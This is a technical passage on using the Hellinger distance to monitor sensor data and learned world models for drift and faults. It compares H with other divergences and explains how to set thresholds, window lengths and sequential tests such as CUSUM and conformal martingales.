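Both papers cite the encyclopedia entry with the punctuation example for the condition on negative elements. Abdi states the condition there, but adds that people generally use the distance for profiles, which are lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Normalising matters in Abdi's own example, where Rousseau's sample contains 26,974 punctuation marks and Chateaubriand's 198,451. Abdi converts the counts to shares first and gets an H of 0.021. The same formula gives 199 for the raw counts, nearly all of it because Chateaubriand's sample is seven times as long.

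So the condition applies to the probabilities, not the quantity they describe. A temperature can be −20 °C, but its probability can't be negative. In the motor example, the model predicted 50 units, the sensor read 58, and H was 0.85. Subtracting 100 from every power value changes the prediction to −50 and the reading to −42, but H is still 0.85.

The vehicle monitor depends on this, because its states include rates of change, which are negative whenever a quantity falls, and its normal distributions give some probability to values below 0 and above 1. Neither causes a problem in the overlap integral.

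Scaling the data can't make H more suitable either, because H doesn't change with the units, and nor do the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or total variation. The Wasserstein distance does change, because it measures how far probability has to move. Gibbs and Su give its upper limit as the largest distance between any two possible values, which is 1 for data confined to 0 to 1. If scaling favours any distance, it favours Wasserstein.

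The word "normalised" may have caused the confusion because it has two meanings. Normalised data lie in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, while a normalised distribution has a total probability of 1. The documentation of the data-mining library *ELKI* (2019) uses the second meaning when it describes its Hellinger function, which assumes that the input vectors are normalised probability distributions.

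### Readings in place of probabilities

Suppose two sensors both read 0.9 at one moment and 0.1 at another. Applying the Hellinger formula directly to (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.632, but this isn't a distance between distributions because neither pair sums to 1. If we first rescale each pair to sum to 1, both become (0.5, 0.5), so the distance is 0 and the ninefold drop in both readings is lost.

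The raw version can also exceed 1, the normal maximum of H. With ten sensors instead of two, the same drop gives 1.41. The formula √(1 − BC) also no longer agrees with the one based on differences. It gives 0.89 instead of 0 when (0.1, 0.1) is compared with itself, and for (0.9, 0.9) compared with itself it requires the square root of a negative number.

Square roots also give extra weight to changes at the low end of the scale, as they do for small probabilities. There is usually no reason to want this for a motor's power, but there is one for histogram counts, which *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) traces to a 1950 result by Freeman and Tukey. The chance variation in a count grows with the count, but the variation in its square root stays about the same. A count expected to be 100 typically varies by 10, and one expected to be 10,000 varies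 by 100, but their square roots both vary by about 0.5. H therefore gives chance variation about the same weight in full and nearly empty bins, provided each bin holds more than a few readings.

Some engineers knowingly put other numbers into the formula. In *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models*, Mitrevski and Plöger (2023) monitored the motor currents of a logistics robot's four driven wheels, which are correlated in normal operation. They computed the correlation for each of the six pairs of wheels over a sliding window of 100 readings. They then trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a probability distribution, on runs of ten successive correlations.

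While the robot drives, the network generates a run of ten values like those it learned from, and the monitor applies the Hellinger formula to the generated and observed runs. The threshold is the average score on the training data plus three standard deviations. The ten correlations don't add up to 1, and Mitrevski and Plöger say they "abuse the Hellinger distance" by using raw measurements in place of probabilities. Their score can reach 2.24 if all ten values lie between 0 and 1. The condition on negative elements does apply to the data in a method like this, because the formula takes the square root of each value and a correlation can be negative.

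To test the monitor, they cut the connection to one wheel and then to another, and later reconnected both. Of the time steps the monitor flagged, 88.6% were faulty (precision), and it flagged 75.6% of all faulty time steps (recall). They attribute the lower recall to the long correlation window, which delays detection. When they replaced the network with a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of normal distributions) and kept the same distance, precision rose to 92.1% but recall fell to 34.6%.

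The learned model therefore made a large difference to the results, but the contribution of the distance is less clear. Mitrevski and Plöger found the ordinary straight-line distance unsuitable, but they give no figures for it, and they expect that other distances could match H. A score can be useful without being a distance between distributions, as long as its threshold comes from its own values in normal operation. But the 88.6% is not evidence of how well H compares probability distributions.

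### What scaling is good for

Two histograms are comparable only if they have the same bin edges. When every feature runs from 0 to 1, one set of edges, such as 20 bins of width 0.05, works for all of them. Scaling also gives each histogram the finite range it needs.

Normalisation matters more for the learning step. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that any method that computes distances between data points needs features with similar ranges. Otherwise the features with wide ranges dominate, and anomalies in the others can go undetected. The clustering algorithm in the vehicle models computes such distances. If the steering angle varied by 0.5 radians and the power by 100 units, moving the steering through its whole range would affect the distance less than a one-unit change in power. This is a good reason to scale the vehicle data, but it has no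 bearing on the choice of H.

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) points out that when data are scaled by their minimum and maximum, a single extreme value can squeeze most of them into a narrow part of the range. Suppose a motor's power normally lies between 0 and 100 units, but the training data include one corrupted reading of 10,000. After scaling, all the genuine readings lie between 0 and 0.01, in the lowest of the 20 bins, so H stays close to 0 even if the power rises from 20 units to 80. Scaling by the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) avoids this, but the results no longer lie between 0 and 1.

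### Readings outside the training range

The minimum and maximum come from the training data. Drift can push new readings outside that range, and even normal readings can fall outside it. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) reports that many signals from two water plants used as test beds had different ranges in the training and test data.

How the software handles out-of-range readings can determine whether the monitor works. If the user fixes a histogram's range, the Python numerical library NumPy ignores values outside it. The machine-learning library scikit-learn can clip new values to the training range, but this setting is off by default.

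Suppose a motor's power varied evenly between 0 and 100 units in training, and a fault now pushes half of the readings to 130. With 20 bins, H depends on how the monitor handles those readings:

| Readings above 100 | H |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 0 |
| Clipped to 100 | 0.41 |
| Counted in an extra bin | 0.54 |

Dropping out-of-range readings is the worst option, because the remaining readings look exactly like the training data and the histogram may not show that any are missing. Berg (2019), in *Histgrom density estimation (density kwarg) with out of range values*, a message to NumPy's mailing list, points out that NumPy discards such values even when it computes a probability density, and that the density should then arguably not add up to 1. Dividing each count by the number of all readings, including the discarded ones, gives a total below 1 when any have been dropped.

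Clipping keeps part of the signal in this example, but it can hide a change completely. If the motor normally runs between 96 and 100 units and now runs at 130, the clipped readings fall into the same top bin as before, and H is 0. Clipping also weakens the score for a single reading. If the model predicts 95 units with a standard deviation of 2, the sensor's standard deviation is 3, and the reading is 130, H is 1.00 to two decimal places. Clipping the reading to 100 reduces H to 0.64, below the 0.80 threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate for this filter.

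*Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) offers some counterevidence. Its detector clips new values to the training range, and the paper describes this as unlikely to hide anomalies and reports no case where it did. But the detector scores individual records by how poorly a network reconstructs them, so the result doesn't carry over to a histogram whose top bin was already full.

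A compromise is to clip much farther out. *Cluster-Aware Causal Mixer for Online Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) scales the data by the training minimum and maximum, then clips at −4 and +4. This limits the effect of extreme values on the model, but an upward drift of up to three times the training range remains visible.

Scaling each new window by its own minimum and maximum is worse than any of these. If every reading doubles, the scaled window is unchanged and H is 0. The study of water plants therefore uses the training minimum and maximum for the test data too, and warns that scaling the two sets separately gives misleading results. A drift monitor should do the same, leave the values unclipped, and have an extra bin at each end of the histogram.

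### Better reasons for choosing H

An extra bin is normally empty in the reference, and H has an advantage over some other measures in this case because it stays finite. Suppose the reference window has speed shares of 0.5 slow, 0.5 medium and 0 fast, and the new window has 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new window from the reference is infinite, because it includes the logarithm of 0.2 divided by 0. In the opposite direction it is only 0.22. The population stability index, the sum of the two directions, is also infinite.

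Engineers have ways around this, but none is satisfactory. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* mentions two: setting the term for the empty bin to zero, and merging bins until none is empty. In this example, the first gives a population stability index of 0.045 and the second gives 0.041. Both are under 0.10, which by the usual rule of thumb means little change, although a fifth of the readings are now of a kind absent from the reference.

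Another option, smoothing, replaces the zero with a small number. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then 0.88 with 0.001 and 2.26 with 0.000001, so the score depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. H needs no smoothing, since the square root of 0 is 0. It is 0.32 here, and replacing the zero with 0.001 would change it only to 0.30.

*Evaluating Gaussianity of heterogeneous fractional Brownian motion* (2025), a physics paper, uses H to compare distributions of particle movements because H is symmetric and has a fixed upper limit. Both are properties of H, so they hold whatever the range of the data. The upper limit makes scores from different sensors easier to plot together, but the scores can still have different normal levels and need different thresholds.

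Symmetry matters less for a monitor, because the reference and the new window have fixed roles and a designer can always use the same direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It matters more when neither distribution is the reference, as when an operator compares two vehicles.

The next table compares H with four alternatives, mostly using the definitions in Gibbs and Su. The "new event" column uses the speed example above, with slow, medium and fast one step apart. The last two columns compare two normal distributions with equal standard deviations (SD) and means 10 or 100 SD apart.

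| Measure | Range | Symmetric | New event | 10 SD apart | 100 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 0 to 1 | yes | 0.32 | 0.999998 | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0 to infinity | no | infinite or 0.22 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 to 0.693 | yes | 0.075 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | yes | 0.20 | 0.9999994 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 0 to the width of the data's range | yes | 0.3 steps | 10 SD | 100 SD |

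The Hellinger distance (H), Jensen–Shannon and total variation are all symmetric, bounded and finite when a bin is empty. These properties are good reasons to choose any of the three over the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the population stability index, but not to choose H over the other two. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* recommends Jensen–Shannon when some categories are small. The Jensen–Shannon divergence violates the triangle inequality, but its square root satisfies it, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes.

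H has an exact formula for normal distributions, which Jensen–Shannon lacks, so it is convenient inside a Kalman filter. It is also convenient for several independent quantities, because their joint overlap is the product of their separate overlaps. Total variation, however, is easier to explain to an operator.

An infinite score can be useful, because an operator may well want the strongest possible alarm when an event happens that the reference rules out. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* argues that the population stability index's extreme sensitivity is valuable when the monitored population is normally stable. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, warns that Jensen–Shannon captures very rare events less well than the population stability index, but recommends it for small samples, where a single rare reading would otherwise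 make the score infinite.

### The cost of an upper limit

As two distributions move apart, H rises quickly at first and then levels off near its maximum of 1. For two normal distributions with equal standard deviations, it is 0.34 when the means are one standard deviation apart, 0.63 at two, 0.93 at four and 0.994 at six. Beyond about 17 standard deviations, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1.

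When H is computed from histograms, it ignores the order of the bins. If a motor always ran between 40 and 45 units, H is 1 whether it now runs between 50 and 55 or between 90 and 95.

H can still raise an alarm when it saturates at 1, because any sensible threshold is below 1. But once saturated, it can't show the operator how bad the fault is or whether it is getting worse. H stays at 1 while a motor drifts from 10 units too high to 50 units too high, and it is still 1 when a repaired motor is halfway back to normal. The Wasserstein distance would rise from 10 units to 50 during the drift and fall during the recovery. The quantity −ln BC also distinguishes large gaps between normal distributions, but it is infinite for histograms with no occupied bins in common.

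Fuad (2026), in *Physics-driven Comparative Analysis of Various Statistical Distance Metrics and Normalizing Functions*, found this limit in real measurements. The study compared 6,982 electron signals with 14,146 photon signals from a germanium radiation detector, using how sharply each signal rose. The two groups were separate but not as far apart as the scale allowed. Even so, of the seven distances compared, H, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and the Fisher–Rao distance (the angle on the sphere, rescaled to run from 0 to 1) were the most likely to equal 1. The Wasserstein distance was among the least likely.

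Fuad nevertheless preferred the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because the Wasserstein distance varied with the bin width and was unstable in small samples. Neither reason is decisive. The paper's Wasserstein formula omits the width of each step, which could by itself make the result depend on the bins. Fuad also lists the square root of Jensen–Shannon among the least stable distances in small samples.

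The Wasserstein distance has other drawbacks. Categories such as scanner models have no natural distance between them, so someone has to invent one. Rare extreme values can also dominate it. Gibbs and Su cite a distribution with probability 1/n at the value n and the rest at 0. Its Wasserstein distance from a distribution entirely at 0 is 1 for every n, even if only one reading in a million is nonzero, whereas H for the same pair shrinks towards 0 as n grows. A monitor could therefore use H to trigger alerts and the Wasserstein distance to report how far the readings have moved.

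H also approaches its limit when a monitor combines many quantities, even if each differs only a little. *Stability of Quantum Computers* (2024), which uses H to track how the error rates of quantum hardware change over time, suggests either averaging the separate distances, as histogram detectors do, or taking the d-th root of the combined BC, where d is the number of quantities, before computing H. For the machine with 50 sensors and a BC of 0.99 for each, taking the root reduces the score from 0.63 to 0.10, the value for a single sensor. But it also lowers the score when only one sensor is faulty. If 49 sensors match perfectly and one has a BC of 0.01, the ordinary H is 0.995 and the rescaled one is only 0.30.

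## Setting the threshold and the window length

When a monitor compares histograms, chance variation in the readings makes H positive even if the model is exactly right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of ten bins. A window of 100 readings will almost never put exactly ten in every bin, so the observed shares will differ a little from 0.1. The threshold has to lie above the H that this variation produces.

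### How large H gets by chance

The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whatever the count's size, so the square root of a bin's observed share has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of readings. Each bin therefore adds about 1/(4n) to the sum of squared differences, and H² is half that sum. The shares must add up to 1, which removes one bin's worth of variation, so with k bins H² averages about (k − 1)/(8n).

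The whole distribution of H is also known approximately. The quantity 8nH² equals the Freeman–Tukey statistic, which is four times the sum of (√observed count − √expected count)² over the bins. Harremoës and Vajda derive this statistic from the Hellinger divergence in *Consistency of various φ-divergence statistics*. According to Gaunt's *Bounds for the chi-square approximation of the power divergence family of statistics* (2021), it approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom as n grows. The thresholds below come from that distribution and assume that the reference is known exactly.

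| Readings | Bins | Typical H | H exceeded by 5% of windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.06 | 0.074 |

A reference histogram built from m earlier readings also varies by chance, so nm/(n + m) replaces n in the formulas. For two windows of 100 readings and ten bins, the typical H rises to 0.15 and the 5% threshold to 0.21.

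The approximation needs enough readings in every bin. With 100 readings in ten equal bins, a correction that Gaunt quotes raises the average of 8nH² from 9 to about 9.4, which hardly matters. With 100 readings in 100 equal bins, the average is about 180 instead of 99. That is above the textbook 5% threshold of 123, so almost every window would raise a false alarm. Stray readings in bins that should be empty also matter, because each can raise 8nH² by as much as 4. With ten bins the 5% threshold is 16.9, so a few strays can bring 8nH² most of the way there.

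### How many readings a change needs

A window has to be long enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Because BC multiplies over independent readings, the false alarm and missed detection rates of the best possible test add up to at most BCⁿ after n readings. If the true H is 0.1, BC is 0.99, and 299 readings are enough to bring this sum down to 0.05. The upper bound on total variation shows that no test can reach 0.05 with fewer than 116 readings.

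The best possible test requires knowing both distributions, but in monitoring, only the reference is known. The last column of the table is for a test that computes H from a ten-bin histogram and allows a 2.5% chance of each kind of error.

| True H | No test can do it with fewer than | Always enough for the best test | Ten-bin histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 465 | 1,197 | 1,510 |
| 0.1 | 116 | 299 | 380 |
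| 0.2 | 29 | 74 | 95 |

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of readings needed is proportional to 1/H², where H is the Hellinger distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. The paper uses H instead of total variation because total variation has no such simple rule for repeated readings.

This rule treats the two kinds of error alike, but operators usually want far fewer false alarms than missed detections. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that H alone then does not determine how many readings are needed. Suppose a fault code never occurs in normal operation but appears in 1% of readings after a change. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first code gives no false alarms and needs 299 readings to catch 95% of changes. H is the same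 if the code instead appears in 1% of normal readings and disappears after the change. But normal operation can then produce a run without codes by chance, so a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 requires 917 readings.

### Bins and delay

More bins mean more chance variation. For a true H of 0.1 and the same error rates as in the table, a histogram needs about 220 readings with two bins, 380 with ten and 560 with 31. But merging bins can hide a change, as when slow and fast driving share a bin. Going from ten bins to 31 reduces the number of readings needed if it raises the true H by more than about 21%.

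*Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows how the number of readings needed grows when there are very many categories. If the reference is known, the best tests need on the order of √k/H² readings for k categories, so four times as many categories require twice as many readings. If the reference is itself a sample, the order is the smaller of k^(3/4)/H² and k^(2/3)/H^(8/3). For 100 categories and an H of 0.1, that is about three times as many readings as with a known reference, ignoring constant factors, so a long reference recording is worth collecting.

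Longer windows also delay the alarm, because a sliding window still contains old readings after a change. When half the window is new, a small change produces only about half its full H. The number of new readings needed is about √(n × n₀), where n is the window length and n₀ is the shortest window that could detect the change. Suppose a monitor uses a window of 380 readings, long enough to detect an H of 0.1, and a change with a full H of 0.2 occurs. A window of 95 could have detected it, but this monitor needs 190 new readings. At ten readings a second, that takes 19 seconds instead of 9.5.

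A designer should choose the window length to suit the smallest change worth an alarm. If large changes need a quick response, a second, shorter window can run alongside the first, though it will add false alarms.

### Ways to set the threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The default drift application in MLRun, an open-source platform for running machine-learning models, computes H, total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from histograms, then compares the result with separate cut-offs for possible and detected drift. WhyLabs' *drift algorithms*, the documentation of another monitoring tool, describes presets that use H with a threshold the user can set. A fixed threshold is safe only if someone has worked out how large H gets by chance for that window length and number of bins.

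Banks commonly rebuild a credit model when the population stability index reaches 0.25, whatever the sample size. For small changes the index is about 8H², so this cut-off corresponds to an H of about 0.18. To show the effect of using the same cut-off for every sample size, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, simulated a million data sets for each setting, with either no change or a moderate one (an index of 0.1, or H of about 0.11).

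| Borrowers | No change, 5 bins | No change, 10 bins | Moderate change, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.03% |

Each entry is the share of data sets that reached the cut-off. With 500 borrowers, the fixed rule almost never detects the moderate change, even though 8nH² averages over 50 and its 5% threshold is 16.9.

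A second common rule sets the threshold at the mean of past scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Ditzler and Polikar's detector applies a version of it to changes in H. The multiple corresponds to a known false alarm rate only if the scores are roughly normal. Windowed scores are fairly close to normal. For 100 readings and ten bins, the mean plus three standard deviations is 0.18, and about 0.3% of windows exceed it, compared with 0.13% for a normal distribution. The rule fails for single readings, whose scores are much less normal. For a correct Kalman filter with equal spreads, H averages 0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the same rule gives a threshold of 1.07, and the monitor would never raise an alarm because H can't exceed 1.

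Setting the threshold at a quantile of scores on normal data that the model has not seen avoids assuming a shape for the score distribution. If 5% of these held-out scores are above the threshold, about 5% of future normal scores should be too, provided the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their probabilities. The method also requires enough scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes how much the real false alarm rate for a particular calibration set can differ from the target. With 99 independent scores and a 5% target, the real rate is between 2% and 9% for 90% of calibration sets. With 999 scores, the range is 3.9% to 6.2%.

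Robot monitors often have few calibration runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports that five are too few to set a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, because the next normal run has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five. Updating the threshold during operation helps only if the new scores come from normal runs. The monitor in that study flagged 94% of failing episodes when it updated after successes only, but 29% when it also updated after failures.

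The quantile can also fail because the new runs differ from the calibration runs. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested a simple alarm for robots that goes off when a task has taken longer than 95% of the successful calibration runs. On a sorting task, it went off in 16% of the successful test runs instead of the expected 5%.

The fourth option is to simulate from the model. The program draws a window of readings from the predictive distribution, computes H against that same distribution, repeats this thousands of times and takes the 95% point. This needs no normal data, and it works for nearly empty bins, where the chi-squared approximation fails. In *An introduction to how χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport*, Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2012) recommend this kind of computation over the approximation. They also argue that Euclidean distance often beats the classical tests by a wide margin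 when the model's probabilities are far from equal.

Setting the threshold by simulation assumes that a healthy model is exactly right, which no learned model is. With 10,000 readings per window and ten bins, the simulated 5% threshold is 0.015, so a harmless misfit of 0.03 would set off an alarm in practically every window. A threshold taken from a quantile of held-out scores avoids this because those scores already include the usual misfit. I expect the held-out quantile to be the better default for most monitors, with simulation as a check when normal data are scarce.

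Potgieter and colleagues allow for harmless misfit by having the user state how large a shift is tolerable, such as 5 percentage points in any category. They then set the threshold using the non-central chi-squared distribution, which describes the statistic when the true distance is not zero. The same approach works for H. An operator who tolerates a true H of 0.03 would raise the threshold in the example from 0.015 to 0.037. With very many categories, tolerating misfit takes much more data. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that tolerating a small H, rather than none, raises the order of the required sample size from √k to k/log k. For 10,000 categories, that is an increase from roughly 100 to 1,100, before constant factors.

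### Checking again and again

Each of these thresholds controls the false alarm rate of a single check. At ten checks a second, a 1% rate means an average of 360 false alarms an hour, so *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) advises developers to report false alarms per operating hour.

Successive checks are not independent. If a window of 300 readings moves forward by one reading at a time, neighbouring windows share 299 readings and have almost the same H. The average is still 360 false alarms an hour, but they come in bursts, so an operator sees fewer separate incidents.

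Checking once per full window is simpler to reason about. At ten readings a second, a window of 300 gives 120 checks an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate per check produces 1.2 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one a day requires a rate of one in 2,880 per check. With ten bins, this raises the threshold on H only from 0.095 to 0.113, for about 29 times fewer false alarms.

Another remedy is to raise an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps, as *EqC* (2026) does with its failure signal. If scores were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, three in a row would do so about once in a million checks. Such runs occur far more often with overlapping windows, so the number of steps and the threshold have to be tuned together on real sequences.

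For tasks with a beginning and an end, the designer can control false alarms per run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes the highest score in each normal run and sets the threshold at a quantile of those maxima. The share of new normal runs that contain any alarm should then be no higher than the designer chose. Setting a separate quantile for each moment of the run does not give that guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such guarantees hold on average over many possible calibration sets and do not ensure that the monitor detects failures.

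Correlation between the readings themselves is a bigger problem, because it changes the chance level of H. If a slow sensor repeats each value ten times, a window of 300 readings holds only 30 separate values. With ten bins, the typical H is then 0.19 instead of 0.06, so a chi-squared threshold computed for 300 readings is far too low. A quantile of H from held-out windows still works as a threshold, because windows from the same sensor have the same correlation.

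### Tests that run without a fixed window

The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, needs no window length, but it requires a reference distribution p and a specific changed distribution q. For each reading x, the monitor adds log(q(x)/p(x)) to a running total and resets the total to 0 whenever it becomes negative. The added term is negative on average when readings come from p and positive when they come from q. If the alarm threshold is log γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ readings.

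After a change, the total rises on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p per reading, so the delay is roughly log γ divided by that divergence. In the first speed example, the divergence is 0.032. At ten readings a second, the delay is about 324 readings if we allow one false alarm an hour and about 422 if we allow one a day, so about ten more seconds of delay reduces false alarms by a factor of 24.

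CUSUM's weakness is that someone has to specify q. Conformal martingales need neither q nor p. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a betting game. The monitor ranks each new score among the earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value, the share of scores at least as high. If the scores are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit of wealth and bets that the p-values are not uniform. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 minus the p-value, which increases the wealth when scores are unusually high.

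Nobody can expect to gain by betting on uniform numbers, so by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The bets depend only on the ranks of the scores, so the guarantee still holds when the score is H, despite its offset and upper limit. The bet above needs at least 12 readings to reach 100, because each reading multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5.

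An ordinary conformal martingale raises an alarm at any lasting change, harmful or not. Prinster and colleagues weight the earlier scores so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs. In their example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The monitor should not raise an alarm if patients become younger, because the model handles younger patients well. It should raise one if the population becomes much older or a new microbe causes severe illness in children. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If the main one raises an alarm and the inputs look normal, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. In simulations of these three cases, the method responded as intended.

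The plain martingale also detects a change slowly after a long quiet period, because losing bets shrink the wealth, which then has to recover after the change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) gives an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change. After 30 normal days, the alarm would come at least about 2.7 days late.

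Their solution starts a new bettor at every reading and adds up the bettors' wealth with weights. If the weights sum to at most 1, the total is an e-process, which means that without a change its expected value never exceeds 1, whenever the monitor stops. An alarm at 20 then limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. If every weight is 1, an alarm at γ instead guarantees an average of at least γ readings before a false alarm. When the method also learns a good score from the data, the detection delay approaches log T divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the e-process, where T is the time of the change, and log γ divided by the same divergence for the unweighted version. They prove that no method can do better asymptotically. In a simulation where the mean of normal data shifted by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting alone made detection about 350 times faster for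 the latest changes tested.

Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm makes sense when an alarm stops a production line. For a monitor that runs for years, guaranteeing an average time between false alarms is more natural, but a long average still allows early false alarms. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also bound the probability of a false alarm within the first m readings by m/γ. If γ is a day's worth of readings, the probability of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 1 in 24.

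These methods assume that scores are independent, or at least exchangeable, and a motor's power readings are neither. With a predictive model, the monitor can instead compute the probability that the model gave to values below each reading. If one-step-ahead predictions of a continuous quantity are right, these probabilities are uniform and independent even when the readings are strongly correlated, because each prediction already takes past readings into account. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) tests that uniformity with e-values, the single-step version of these bets. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses them to show when a forecaster becomes miscalibrated, since the accumulated evidence can rise steadily well before it crosses the formal threshold.

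Forecasts more than one step ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) corrects for this by multiplying the alarm threshold by e × ln(h) for forecasts h steps ahead, where e is about 2.72 and h is at least 2. At a 5% error rate, the threshold for forecasts ten steps ahead rises from 20 to 125.

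## Prediction error, likelihood and other scores for the same task

A threshold taken from held-out scores works for any score that rises when a model fits badly, so a designer doesn't have to use H. Most of the recent monitors of learned world models use other scores. A world model is a neural network that predicts how a robot, machine or game will change next, given what has happened so far and the next action. Many world models compress each image or set of readings into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and make their predictions in that form.

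### What goes in and what comes out

| Score | What goes in | What comes out | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | predicted value and reading | a gap in the units of the data | one predicted value |
| Error divided by spread | the same, plus the predicted spread | a number of standard deviations | a value and a spread |
| Negative log-likelihood (NLL) | the predicted density at the reading | a number with no upper limit | a full predictive density |
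| Mahalanobis distance | a list of numbers and a reference set from normal running | a number of standard deviations | any list of numbers, such as errors or latent states |
| Latent divergence | the distribution of the state before and after the reading | a number from 0 to infinity | both distributions |
| H | predictive and evidence distributions | a number from 0 to 1 | a predictive distribution |

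Prediction error requires the least from the model. When the model is a Kalman filter, this error is called the innovation, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used it on vehicles before their group switched to Hellinger distance. A monitor can compute prediction error on the readings or on the latent states. A related score, reconstruction error, comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. The autoencoder learns only from normal data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

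NLL is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the actual reading. For a normal prediction of one quantity it is

NLL = NIS/2 + ½ ln(2πS)

where S is the variance the model expected for the reading, or P + R in a Kalman filter. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection*, describe the two parts as the size of the violation and the model's own uncertainty. Like the spread factor in H, the uncertainty part doesn't depend on the latest reading. It does depend on the units. Switching from watts to milliwatts adds 6.9 to every NLL, so a threshold can't move from one sensor to another.

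Subtracting one model's NLL from another's cancels the units. *Detectability of Subtle Anomalies in Dynamical Systems via Log-Likelihood Ratio* (2026) sums these differences to tell two slightly different dynamical systems apart, and studies how the probability of a positive or negative total depends on the number of measurements. CUSUM uses the same running total but adds resets.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a list of numbers x lies from the centre μ of a reference set, allowing for the set's covariance matrix Σ:

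distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The spread here comes from past data, not from the model's current prediction. The method also has to invert Σ, so the reference set must have more members than x has entries.

Latent divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the state estimate after the reading from the prediction before it. A Kalman filter has both, and for one quantity the divergence is

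½ [ln(P/V) + V/P − 1 + (change in the estimate)²/P]

where V is the variance after the correction. H in the vehicle monitor compares the prediction with the reading alone, while this score compares it with an estimate that already includes the prediction. If the sensor is poor, the estimate moves only a small part of the way towards the reading, so a given miss raises the divergence much less than it would with a precise sensor.

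### The scores on one motor

The next table uses the motor filter again, with a sensor standard deviation of 3. The model is sharp in the first three rows and vague in the last two.

| Predicted standard deviation | Miss | Miss ÷ spread | NLL | Latent divergence | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.55 | 2.36 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.2 | 4.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 80 | 22 | 248 | 76 | 1.00 |
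| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 3.93 | 1.42 | 0.68 |

If the reference set is recorded while the model is sharp, the Mahalanobis distance on the raw errors equals the size of the raw error divided by 3.6 in every row. For a single quantity, it therefore ranks readings exactly as the size of the raw error does.

For the sharp model, H passes 0.999 at a miss of about 18 units and barely changes beyond that. NLL keeps growing with the square of the miss, so one corrupted reading can dominate an average. In a 100-reading window, a single reading that is 80 units off adds as much to the total NLL as a shift of 8 units in every reading, but it raises the average H by less than 0.01. *Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Time Series Data with Scaled Bregman Divergence* describes similar instability in detectors that use the Kullback–Leibler or Pearson divergence, which can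 also grow without limit.

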